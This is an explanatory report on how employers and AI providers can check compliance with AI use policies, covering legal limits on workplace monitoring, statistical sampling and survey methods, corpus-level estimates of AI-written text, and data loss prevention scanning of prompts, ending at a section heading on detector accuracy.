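# Can AI use policies be verified without pervasive monitoring of users?

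## AI use policies and where a breach can be seen

An AI use policy is a rule that an employer, institution or AI provider makes about what people may put into an AI system or use it for. A law firm may forbid its staff to paste client data into a public chatbot such as ChatGPT, and a scientific conference may forbid reviewers to upload unpublished manuscripts. Both are input restrictions, which bar certain material from entering the system. Providers also make rules for their customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to use its Claude models to write malware, break into systems without the owner's permission or mount denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails. Anthropic gave these bans their own section in September 2025, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025).

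People break both kinds of rule. The Dutch trade magazine Computable describes a telecom employee who entered a file of customers' addresses into a chatbot, one of several cases known to the Dutch data protection authority. It also reports that staff often use chatbots against their employer's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations.

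It is harder to say what would count as evidence that people are following such a rule. An employer or a provider could record everything they type and read it. Many employers already have some of the equipment. In the Associated Press article *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, Bussewitz (2026) found that thousands of employers track workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications. How much an employer or a provider could learn by recording less depends first on what it is trying to establish.

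### Stating, preventing, detecting and verifying

An employer that collects signatures on its AI policy has evidence that staff know the rule, but no evidence of whether they follow it. The wording alone can still change behaviour, though not always as intended. In *Everyone's using AI at work. Here's how companies can keep data safe* (Goldman, 2025), the head of information security at 1Password, a password-protection company, said that the way the company had written its AI policy made many employees overly cautious.

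An organisation can try to prevent a breach, for instance by blocking chatbot sites on the office network, or detect one after it has happened. The Dutch city of Eindhoven detected a breach first and then tried to prevent more. According to Dutch news reports recounted in Illingworth (2026), *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, a sample check of the council's outgoing traffic in autumn 2025 showed that staff had uploaded personal data to public AI websites, including youth-care documents, internal reports and CVs. On 23 October the council reported the leak to the data protection authority and banned public AI sites for its staff. It could not say how much data had leaked. In June 2026 a broadcaster reported that more than 1,000 documents had been uploaded in a single month.

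Verification means obtaining evidence that people are following a policy, and a lack of alarms is weak evidence. If a company's checks cover 70 percent of its staff's AI use and catch half of the breaches there, they miss 65 of every 100 breaches, assuming breaches are spread evenly. A month without alarms could therefore mean that staff followed the policy or that the checks missed the breaches. Large enforcement figures are also weak evidence of compliance. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure combines violations of several policies. Calculating a compliance rate would also require the total number of accounts and the number of violators who weren't caught.

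A firm can estimate how often a group breaks a policy from a sample of its prompts, without knowing who wrote them. It might find, for example, that 3 percent of the prompts from its tax department contain client data. Checking one employee's conduct requires records that identify her, and it takes far more surveillance to show that she followed the rule than to show that she broke it. One logged prompt can be enough to show a breach, but to show that she complied, the firm would need every prompt she wrote on every device, including her own phone.

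Employers do not always need evidence about individuals. In *AI in the Workplace*, the lawyer Westhoeve (2026) attributes the Eindhoven leak to ignorance and convenience, not malice. If that is right, each department's breach rate would give the council most of the information it needs to decide on training or an approved tool. Disciplining someone, however, requires evidence about that person.

### The path of a prompt

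When an employee pastes a client's letter into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the text passes through several points where someone could observe it.

A breach can first be seen on the **device**, where monitoring software can record keystrokes, open programs and the screen. A manager who opens a screenshot of a chatbot window can read the prompt and the reply, along with whatever else was on the screen. *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025), from the Irish legal network PILA, reports that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a company €40,000 over surveillance that included such software. The software logged idle periods, websites and programs and took regular screenshots. Slovenia's data protection authority imposed a fine of €75,474 for software that let an employer follow everything on one employee's computer, including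 private messages and audio conversations, according to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 3012*.

In the **browser**, the letter is readable text in the chat box until the employee presses send. An extension installed by the employer can inspect it there, and can warn the employee or block the message before anything is sent. This is narrower than watching the whole device, and it misses any AI program outside the browser.

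The browser then encrypts the message, which on an office network usually crosses the company **gateway**, a relay between staff computers and the web. CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), non-binding guidance on such gateways, lists what an employer may in principle log: the user's identity, the computer's network address, all or part of the web address, the time, the category of site, and whether the gateway let the request through. From the site name and the time, an administrator can tell that this employee opened a chatbot at ten past three, but learns nothing about the letter. Some gateways also decrypt traffic to look for malicious files, which makes the whole prompt readable. The CNIL treats this as a privacy risk and advises employers to exempt low-risk sites, such as those of banks and health services, from decryption and not to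 keep the content unless the gateway finds malware. The guidance expressly excludes data loss prevention, the software that scans outgoing data for restricted material, so it does not settle how far an employer may scan prompts for client data.

At the **provider**, the text is normally readable again, because the model has to process it. The provider can run automated checks and in some circumstances have staff review a conversation. If the account belongs to the company, the employer can see the text here too. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reports from Microsoft's documentation that the company's compliance software audits every interaction with its Copilot assistant and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. The employer has no such record if the employee used a personal account.

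The summary comes back by the same route and goes into a finished document. The client or colleague who reads it may suspect that an AI system helped, but the text usually won't show whether anyone pasted in a confidential letter to produce it.

Whoever can read the prompt often lacks the facts needed to judge it. A provider can read the whole letter but does not know that its sender is a client, or whether the client consented. The employer knows both, but its gateway log may record only the name of a website. The same problem affects the rule on attacks. Anthropic permits security testing that the system's owner has authorised, so the same request for code that exploits a flaw can be legitimate from one customer and a breach from another. The company also says that triggering one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation". For some security work, it asks customers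 to apply for adjusted access through a verification programme, so part of the evidence is outside the conversation.

### What makes monitoring pervasive

Pervasive monitoring here means observation that covers nearly all use, ties it to named people and leaves a record that others can read. Monitoring schemes can vary independently in six ways: the share of use they cover, whether the record holds content or only metadata (who, when and which site), whether it is linked to a name, how long it is stored, what access people have to it, and the consequences for the person observed.

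Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision of the Italian data protection authority, describes how the region of Lombardy logged all its employees' web browsing, including failed attempts to reach blocked sites, and kept the logs for 12 months. The region divided the information needed to link the logs to employees among three suppliers, so none could identify anyone alone. One held the browsing logs with each computer's network address, another could match that address to a particular machine, and the third knew which employee had the machine. The region said that it had never used the logs to check an employee's behaviour.

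The European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned monitoring that was narrow and deep. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, used a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries, and his employer's rules forbade personal use of company computers. The employer recorded his messages in real time from 5 to 13 July 2007. On the last afternoon it summoned him and showed him charts indicating that he used the internet more than his colleagues. He replied that he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes after that summons, the employer produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August.

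| | Lombardy's browsing logs | Bărbulescu's employer | Copilot logs in a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use covered | All staff web browsing | One man's messages over nine days | Every Copilot interaction, nothing typed elsewhere |
| Content or metadata | Metadata | Full text | Full text |
| Link to a name | Only by joining three suppliers' records | Direct | Direct |
| Length of storage | 12 months | Transcript in the disciplinary file | Depends on the employer's settings |
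| Human access | Judicial authorities on request; identification after serious security alerts | A three-member disciplinary board, by the Romanian government's account | Compliance staff |
| Consequences | None from the logs, by the region's account | Dismissal | No known case of discipline over content, according to Illingworth in September 2026 |

Of the three, the Copilot logs come closest to the definition, at least for use of that one tool, although nobody may ever open them. These differences matter to the people observed. *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (Ball, 2021), a review of 398 articles for the European Commission, links excessive monitoring to stress, resistance and lower job satisfaction, and finds that the extent of these harms depends partly on how the monitoring is designed and applied.

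### Why the law asks about less intrusive means

In Europe, the choice among these designs is partly legal. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits employers to the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Courts apply a proportionality test to monitoring. Papuc's *The case Bărbulescu v. Romania, or the fairness of an equilibrium* divides the classical version into appropriateness, necessity and balancing, where the necessity stage checks whether a less restrictive measure would still achieve the aim. An employer would therefore find it hard to justify logging everyone's prompts if an anonymous sample would answer its question.

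The Romanian courts upheld Bărbulescu's dismissal, and one of them reasoned that reading his messages was the only way to test his denial. In 2017 the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had failed to protect his rights. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave clear advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it, whether less intrusive methods would have worked, what consequences it had for the employee, and what safeguards the employee had. In assessing the extent of monitoring, courts were to distinguish the flow of communications from their content, and to consider how long the monitoring lasted and how many people saw the results.

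The judgment faulted the Romanian courts for not properly examining milder methods, but it did not rule that one would have sufficed. The Romanian government argued that Bărbulescu could have protected his privacy in court by disclosing only the names of the accounts he had written to. If those names could show a court that the messages were personal, they could presumably have shown his employer the same thing, so checking only the names might have been a milder method. Checking recipients does not work for an input restriction, because every prompt goes to the same chatbot and only the content shows whether client data went in. A less intrusive check on prompts has to cover fewer of them, avoid having a human read them, or remove users' names.

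Collecting only metadata does not exempt an employer from data protection law either. The Italian authority found Lombardy's division of its records an insufficient safeguard because the region could combine them through its suppliers and trace browsing to individuals, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Metadati il Garante interviene sull'estensione del periodo di conservazione* explains. It ordered the region to cut storage from 365 days to 90 unless it anonymised the logs, and to anonymise records of attempts to reach blocked sites. Lombardy can still count these attempts but cannot identify who made them. The authority fined the region €50,000, half of it for the browsing logs, according to DLA Piper's *Italy the Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata* (2025). The GDPR sets no single time limit for storage, and the French guidance accepts keeping gateway logs for six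 months to a year.

Talking to the employee is sometimes a less intrusive alternative to monitoring. Act legal's *Covert Monitoring of Employees Can Prove Costly for Employers* reports that a Dutch court set aside a dismissal based on covertly collected log-in times, holding that the employer should first have raised its concerns with the employee.

Statutes in Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, but not to show that a milder method would have failed. In *Bărbulescu*, by contrast, notice is one of six factors. California's law is closer to Europe's because its Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's collection of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Web filtering what employers need to know* (2025) recommends that Californian employers consult the draft French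 gateway guidance when applying that Act.

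## Measuring compliance from samples and anonymous answers

A firm can estimate how often its staff paste client data into a chatbot by running a detector, a program that flags prompts that look like breaches, on a fairly small sample of prompts. When breaches are rare, even a good detector can flag more innocent prompts than real breaches, but the firm can correct for this if it knows how often the detector errs. It can also ask its staff, using survey methods that hide each person's answer.

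### How many flagged prompts are real breaches

Suppose staff send 200,000 prompts a day and 0.5 percent of them, or 1,000, break the policy. That 0.5 percent is the base rate. The detector has a recall of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 900 of the 1,000 breaches. Its false positive rate is 1 percent, so it also flags 1,990 of the 199,000 innocent prompts. Only 900 of the 2,890 flagged prompts, or 31 percent, are real breaches. This share is the detector's precision. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the formula is:

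precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table shows what happens to precision when one of the three numbers changes.

| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Breaches flagged | Innocent prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 1,990 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 1,990 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 199 | 82% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 1,900 | 83% |
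| 0.05% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 1,999 | 4% |

Perfect recall would barely raise precision, because recall applies only to the 1,000 real breaches. The false positive rate applies to the other 199,000 prompts, so cutting it to a tenth would raise precision much more. Precision also falls as staff breach the policy less often. If training reduced the breach rate to 0.05 percent, about 96 of every 100 flags would be false. These error rates are illustrative, and a real scanner's error rates depend on the kind of data it has to recognise.

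A firm can measure precision by reading the flagged prompts, but recall is harder to measure. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 paid survey participants against their records on Prolific, the platform where researchers recruited them. A language model identified 73 submissions in which a participant had used ChatGPT even though the study's instructions appeared to forbid AI. The researchers read all 73 and confirmed that the instructions banned AI in 61, a precision of 84 percent. They could not estimate recall because the 73 did not include any cases the model had missed.

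Only 31 percent of flags are correct, so a flag is a reason to look at a prompt but not evidence against the person who wrote it. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, took this approach when it searched submissions to its 2026 meeting for extensive AI-written text that the authors had not disclosed. It used detection tools to choose which papers to send to the academics who oversee reviewing, and said it would act only if one of these academics found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

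### What a random sample shows

A firm can estimate its breach rate without a detector by having someone read a random sample of prompts. If a reviewer reads 300 prompts and finds no breach, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 clean prompts is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts in the sample, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean prompts. The total number of prompts hardly affects the sample size needed, so a firm that sends 20 million a day needs the same 300 as one that sends 200,000.

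A sample can be clean even when staff are breaking the rule. In the example firm, where staff break the rule 1,000 times a day, 300 random prompts would all be clean about 22 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach. A reviewer who doesn't know the client list might miss one in ten, which would raise the upper limit from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

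The firm also has to decide whether it wants a rate per prompt or per person, because the two can differ widely. In the Prolific data, 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but only 1 percent of their submissions involved such help. A random sample of prompts gives the rate per prompt. To estimate how many employees have ever broken the rule, the firm would have to sample people and examine each one's history, which is much more intrusive.

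A detector can reduce the reading. Suppose the firm runs one on a random sample of 2,000 prompts. About 10 of these are breaches, and the detector flags 9 of them along with about 20 innocent prompts. The 29 flags are 1.45 percent of the sample, nearly three times the true breach rate. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this error, which they developed for medical screening tests. The share of prompts that the detector flags, F, combines correct and false flags:

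F = b × r + (1 − b) × f

Solving for the base rate gives:

b = (F − f) / (r − f)

With F at 1.445 percent, the estimate is 0.445 divided by 0.89, or 0.5 percent, which is correct. But it is imprecise, with a standard error (how far the estimate is typically off by chance) of about 0.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent range runs from below zero to 1.1 percent. If the detector happened to flag only 18 prompts, the formula would give a negative breach rate.

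The correction also depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate. A detector with a false positive rate of 1.45 percent would produce the same 29 flags even if nobody at the firm had broken the rule. If the firm assumed the rate was 1 percent, it would wrongly report a breach rate of 0.5 percent. A larger sample would shrink the standard error but would not correct this mistake.

Someone therefore still has to read the 29 flagged prompts. If the reader confirms 9 of them, the firm can ignore the false positive rate and divide 9 by the recall, which gives an estimate of 10 breaches in 2,000 prompts. The standard error falls from 0.30 percentage points to 0.17. Reading all 2,000 prompts would only reduce it to 0.16, so if the firm knows the detector's recall, it can leave the other 1,971 prompts unread and lose little accuracy. The reader doesn't need the senders' names, but the text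 may still reveal who wrote it, and about 20 of the 29 prompts come from people who did nothing wrong.

### Catching and deterring individuals

Sampling is much weaker for catching people. Suppose the firm checks 2 percent of prompts, keeps the senders' names and uses the same detector. It then has a 1.8 percent chance of catching any one breach (0.02 × 0.9). If an employee breaks the rule fifty times, the firm has about a 60 percent chance of catching at least one breach (1 − 0.982^50 ≈ 0.6).

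Light sampling produces fewer false flags against innocent staff. If the firm scanned every prompt, an employee who sent 20 innocent prompts each working day would trigger a false flag about once a week. With 2 percent sampling, she would trigger one about once a year. Precision would stay at 31 percent, because sampling reduces real and false flags in the same proportion.

A light sample finds more of the problem when a few staff commit most of the breaches. Sehgal and colleagues found that 21 of the 408 Prolific workers accounted for 64 percent of the 7,100 AI-assisted submissions, or about 217 each. If the platform had forbidden all such help and had a 1.8 percent chance of catching each case, it would have caught a worker with 217 cases about 98 percent of the time, but a worker with ten cases only 17 percent of the time. These figures assume that the detector is equally likely to miss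 any breach. An employee who always rewords client data in a way that the detector doesn't recognise could break the rule hundreds of times without triggering a flag.

Checks may also deter people from breaking the rule. In economist Gary Becker's simple 1968 model of crime, people compare what they gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it. Suppose pasting in a client's file saves an employee work she values at $10. If the chance of detection is 1.8 percent, the penalty must exceed about $556 to deter her. If the firm checked five times as many prompts, a penalty of about $111 would be enough. The model assumes that she knows the odds and takes small risks seriously, but many people may not.

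The firm's own incentives complicate this. Checking costs money, and there is little reason to pay for it if everyone complies. But if the firm stops checking, staff have little reason to comply. Game theorists call this an inspection game. When the penalty is large enough to deter and catching a breach is worth more than a check costs, neither side can settle on one fixed choice. In equilibrium, both choose at random with these probabilities:

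probability of a check = employee's gain / (recall × penalty)

probability of a breach = cost of a check / (recall × value to the firm of catching a breach)

If the employee gains $10 from a breach and the penalty is $500, the firm checks 2.2 percent of prompts. If a check costs $2 and catching a breach is worth $400 to the firm, staff break the rule in 0.56 percent of prompts. Doubling the penalty leaves the breach rate unchanged, because the firm then checks half as often. The firm can reduce breaches by making checks cheaper, improving recall or placing a higher value on catching breaches. It can also commit publicly to a checking rate somewhat above 2.2 percent and keep to it even when it finds nothing. In the model, staff then comply, although real employees differ in how much they gain from a breach.

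Workers on Prolific faced almost no penalty for using AI. Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the others. In studies confirmed to ban AI, they paid for all 60 submissions on which they made a payment decision. Yet only about 1 percent of submissions were AI-assisted, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Sehgal and colleagues usually did not know whether a study banned AI, so this figure does not measure how often workers broke the rules. But it suggests that most workers did the tasks themselves for reasons other than fear of losing their pay.

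### Asking people without learning their answers

Checks on prompts miss anything that staff type on their own phones. A survey can ask about that, but employees may not want to admit a breach to their employer. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that lets people answer truthfully without revealing whether they have done something.

Each employee spins a spinner that nobody else can see. With probability p, say 75 percent, it lands on the statement "I have put client data into a chatbot". Otherwise it lands on "I have never put client data into a chatbot". The employee answers yes or no to that statement. The employer sees the answer but not the statement, so a "yes" could come from someone who broke the rule or from someone who didn't.

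The employer can still work out the rate for the group. If π is the share of employees who have broken the rule, the expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is:

λ = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)

Rearranging gives Warner's estimator and, for n respondents, its variance:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

variance = λ × (1 − λ) / (n × (2p − 1)²)

If 1,000 employees answer and 40 percent say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30 percent, with a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. Truthful answers to a direct question would give a standard error of 1.4 points, so the employer needs about four and a half times as many respondents to match that precision.

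When breaches are rare, the extra noise can make the result useless. If only 3 percent of the 1,000 employees had broken the rule, the standard error would be 2.8 points, nearly as large as the rate. The method also protects individuals only partly. In the 30 percent example, someone who answered "yes" has a 56 percent chance of having broken the rule, compared with 12.5 percent for someone who answered "no". Moving p closer to 50 percent would hide individuals better but make the estimate noisier.

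Other versions are easier to answer. *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review of ways to reduce bias from people wanting to look good, describes one in which respondents draw a playing card. Depending on the card, they must say yes, say no, or answer honestly. In the crosswise model, respondents see a sensitive statement and a harmless one that is true of a known share of people, such as "My mother was born between January and March." They report only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. *The Crosswise Model for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* presents this simplicity as an important advantage over other indirect techniques.

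All these methods depend on respondents following the instructions. Suppose nobody in a firm has broken the rule, but a tenth of the staff answer Warner's question at random. The share of "yes" answers rises from 25 percent to 27.5 percent, and the formula gives a breach rate of 5 percent. The error can also go the other way. Innocent employees may be reluctant to say "yes" when the spinner requires it, because it sounds like a confession. If a fifth of those who should say "yes" say "no" instead, the estimate falls to minus 10 percent.

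Both errors occur in practice. Leslie John and colleagues reported in 2018 that randomised response produced lower estimates than direct questions in several experiments, and that some of its estimates were negative. They traced this to respondents' fear that innocent answers would look like admissions. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) describes an experiment that compared the crosswise model with randomised response in an online survey on student cheating and plagiarism. In 2017, Höglinger and Diekmann found that the most common form of the crosswise model counted a substantial number of people as having a sensitive trait that they did not have. Many earlier tests could not have detected this because they assumed that higher estimates were more accurate.

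### Indirect surveys of AI use

Researchers have tested these methods on AI rules mainly at universities. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (2025) used randomised response to survey 498 students at a large European university about unauthorised AI use in examinations. With that many respondents and the spinner described above, an estimate of 30 percent would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points.

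Other researchers have used list experiments, which need no spinner or cards. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives both the same list of harmless statements, but adds the sensitive statement to one group's list. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 2.0 in the group with only harmless statements and 2.2 in the other, the sensitive statement is true of about 20 percent of respondents.

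Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used this method with British undergraduates in August 2024. The six harmless statements were about things like wearing reading glasses, and the seventh was about using AI to cheat in an assessment in the last 12 months. Newton estimated from the list experiment that 21.9 percent had cheated this way, while 8.9 percent admitted it when asked directly. He also cites a study in Vietnam by Nguyen and Goto, which found 23.7 percent with a list and 9.6 percent with a direct question.

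Newton's data only weakly support the conclusion that more than half of the students who cheat lie about it when researchers ask them directly. The list estimate has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 35 percent. The direct question also let students answer that they had used AI but did not know if it was cheating, and 9.4 percent chose this answer. The list had no such option, so some of the gap between the two estimates may come from unsure students who counted the statement as true.

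Surveys of this kind miss breaches that respondents don't recognise as breaches. Kapoor, writing for UC Berkeley, describes a study of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities, published in *Science* in May 2026. Answers to an indirect question in spring 2024 indicated that at least 9 percent of the students who used AI had cheated with it. The study's lead researcher, Igor Chirikov, called the figure conservative, partly because students had to recognise that a use was not allowed before they could report it. Likewise, an employee who doesn't realise that a spreadsheet counts as client data will report no breach, however well the survey protects her.

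Surveys can also avoid embarrassing respondents by asking about other people. In a University of Chicago survey, about 60 percent of students said they used AI, while 90 percent believed that the average student on campus did. As The Hechinger Report points out, students may have under-reported their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both.

Unlike most survey researchers, Sehgal and colleagues had a record of what a similar group of people had actually done. They asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. About a fifth answered directly, and 11.3 percent of them said yes. The others took part in a double list experiment, in which every respondent saw two lists, one of them with the sensitive statement added, because this gives a more precise estimate than a single list. The estimate was 14.2 percent, and the difference from the direct answers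 was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The donated chat histories, which came from a separate group, gave a figure of 68.4 percent. All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with only about 63 percent of the survey respondents. But if the donors were typical of weekly users, the true figure among respondents would still be about 43 percent, three times the list estimate, even if no respondent who used ChatGPT less often had ever used AI on a study.

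Dishonesty is only one possible explanation. The donors had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, and many may have forgotten the few times they used AI. Hiding people's answers makes it safer to be honest, but it doesn't help them remember. The language model that classified the chats also made mistakes, and one false positive was enough to count a worker as having used AI.

### Estimating AI use from finished documents

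If a rule concerns AI-written text, an organisation can examine the documents themselves. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced a way to estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the method does not classify individual documents or sentences.

Suppose, for example, that a certain word appears in 5 percent of sentences written by people and 20 percent of those written by AI systems. If it appears in 8 percent of the sentences in a collection, the AI-written share is (8 − 5) / (20 − 5), or 20 percent. This is the same calculation as the Rogan and Gladen correction, with the word as a very poor detector. Its recall is 20 percent and its false positive rate is 5 percent, so it is very weak evidence about any one sentence, but the errors average out over many thousands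 of sentences.

The full method combines many words. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), which applies it to scientific papers and peer reviews, sets out the steps. Researchers measure word frequencies in human-written text and in AI paraphrases of the same text. From these frequencies they calculate how probable each sentence x is if a person wrote it, P(x), and if an AI system wrote it, Q(x). They then find the AI-written share, α, that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising the sum over all sentences of:

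log((1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x))

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the method's error was below 3.5 percent. That accuracy depends on choosing suitable comparison texts. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that two research teams used word frequencies from AI-generated text to estimate the AI share of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. One team estimated 35 percent and the other 18 percent. The paper attributes the difference to the teams' choice of prompts and models.

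The estimate also depends on the human texts used for comparison. If authors in one country already used the example word in 8 percent of their sentences before ChatGPT, comparing them with the worldwide average of 5 percent would wrongly suggest that AI wrote a fifth of their text. To test for this error, *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) applies the method to publications from 2021 as a placebo, and calculates estimates with both a pooled benchmark and a separate one for each country and field.

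Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use without generating any AI text. They took 379 words whose use had risen sharply in biomedical abstracts since ChatGPT appeared, and used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to project how often abstracts would have contained them without AI. The word "these", for example, was projected to appear in 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50 percent. The extra 17 points must have come from the 67 percent of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained the word, so AI contributed to at least 17/67, or 25 percent, of the abstracts. Looking for any of a large set of such words raises this minimum, and in simulations the highest reliable minimum was within two percentage points of the true share.

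Applying the method to 1.19 million open-access papers gives an estimate that 89 percent of those from December 2025 contained some AI-assisted writing, with a standard error of three percentage points. Among 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections. For full papers across 2025, estimates ranged from 28 percent for authors in the UK to 85 percent for those in South Korea. The projection becomes less reliable over time because people may pick up the vocabulary of AI systems or deliberately avoid it.

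These estimates don't require access to anyone's prompts. They measure breaches only if the rule forbids AI-assisted writing altogether, and most of the biomedical authors may have broken no rule. The estimates mostly can't measure breaches of input restrictions, because a finished text rarely shows what its author put into a chatbot.

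## Scanning prompts for restricted data

An organisation that wants to keep client data away from chatbots can use data loss prevention (DLP) software to check each prompt before it is sent. If a prompt matches a rule, the software blocks it, alters it, warns the sender or records the match. The software can check every prompt that passes through it while people read few or none.

### From card numbers to context

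Suppose an employee types: "Draft a reply to Anna Kowalski, who says we charged card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice. Don't mention that we are buying her employer, Brightwater, in March." The employee then pastes a paragraph from the draft purchase agreement below this.

The simplest detector is a pattern rule. A rule for payment cards looks for a string of 13 to 19 digits and applies the Luhn checksum, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The rule matches if the total is a multiple of 10, as it is for every valid card number. A random string of digits passes one time in ten, so a stricter rule also checks the opening digits or looks for a word like "card" nearby. Rules for API keys, the codes that let one program use another, are similar because many keys start with a fixed prefix. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues,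 2026) describes a developer who pastes a live key into a prompt while debugging a login error. The pattern stage of the scanner blocks the prompt and asks for a version without the key.

No pattern rule will recognise the purchase agreement, but the company can register the document in advance. The software turns every run of, say, eight words into a short code called a hash and stores only the hashes. When the employee pastes her paragraph, the software hashes it the same way and finds many matches. This fingerprinting works well on copied text, apart from standard clauses that appear in many contracts. It fails on a paraphrase, and changing every eighth word is enough to leave no run of eight intact.

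To find a name such as Anna Kowalski, the software needs a named-entity model, which labels names, places and organisations by looking at the words around them. *Whistledown* (McMurray and Tirmazi, 2025) describes a tool that has to replace the Korean name So in "My friend So fell down the hill" but keep the word "So" in "So I fell down the hill". The tool first looks up each word in a compressed dictionary of names, which is quick, and runs the slower named-entity model only on words that might be names.

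None of these methods would recognise the planned acquisition as a secret. A language-model classifier might, because it can compare the whole prompt with a written description of what the company restricts, and the words "Don't mention" are a strong hint. The browser extension in *Rescriber* (2024) takes this approach to personal data. It gives a language model a list of categories, such as health and financial information, and tells it to leave out public facts about well-known people.

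### Blocking, masking and replacing

Blocking the prompt is the safest response to a match and the most disruptive. Masking swaps each match for a label, so the chatbot receives "Draft a reply to [NAME]". Replacement swaps each match for a realistic substitute, such as a different name or card number, and restores the originals in the reply. A warning lets the employee decide whether to send the prompt, while logging lets the prompt through and records it. SafeGPT blocks high-risk prompts, asks users to confirm medium-risk ones and masks low-risk details.

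Chatbots can often still give acceptable answers when personal details in a prompt are masked. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, took real chatbot prompts with at least three personal details each and searched for the most heavily redacted version that still produced an acceptable answer. When GPT-5 was answering, they could remove 85.7 percent of the details and make another 8.6 percent vaguer. With the smallest model they tested, they could remove only 19.3 percent. Language models were bad at predicting which details could be removed, and tended to keep too many.

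Some tasks need the real detail. A model cannot apply an age limit to a masked date of birth. With a made-up date it can, but it may reach the wrong decision, and restoring the real date in the reply won't correct that. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 384 prompts in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, using a separate model to score the answers. When users wanted a specific task carried out and the sensitive detail concerned health, answers scored about 14 points lower if the detail was replaced than if it was removed, because the model treated the invented detail as fact. In personal conversations, replacing health details scored 1.6 points better than removing them.

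### PayPal's gateway

PayPal uses masking and replacement in production. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that connects the company's staff and software to AI models from several providers. In September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications, and handled about 200 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day.

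Each request identifies the person or application that sent it, and the gateway first checks whether that sender may use the model. For applications whose data PayPal classifies as needing protection, a DLP layer inspects the prompt with pattern rules and a model trained to detect such data. Both run on PayPal's own systems, so no AI provider receives the text before the inspection. Each application has its own policy, which can block the request, mask the matches or replace them with surrogates in the same format. If the gateway uses surrogates, it holds the original values only while it handles the request and restores them in the reply. It also logs DLP events for security monitoring and audit.

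If an inspection cannot finish, PayPal's gateway does not send the prompt. This matters for verification because a scanner that lets prompts through when it crashes leaves gaps that may go unnoticed. If the gateway works as designed, PayPal can say that every prompt the gateway sent from a covered application passed inspection.

PayPal cannot claim that the inspections found everything. Sasidharan and colleagues write that accuracy varies by type of data and that DLP "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing that no sensitive value is ever sent". They give no precision or recall for the detector. Their benchmark measures the gateway's speed on steps such as checking the caller's identity and finding the right model, but it excludes the DLP scan. In that test, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request and no more than 11 milliseconds to 99 percent of requests, with no failures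 at up to about 2,260 requests a second.

### How accurate the detectors are

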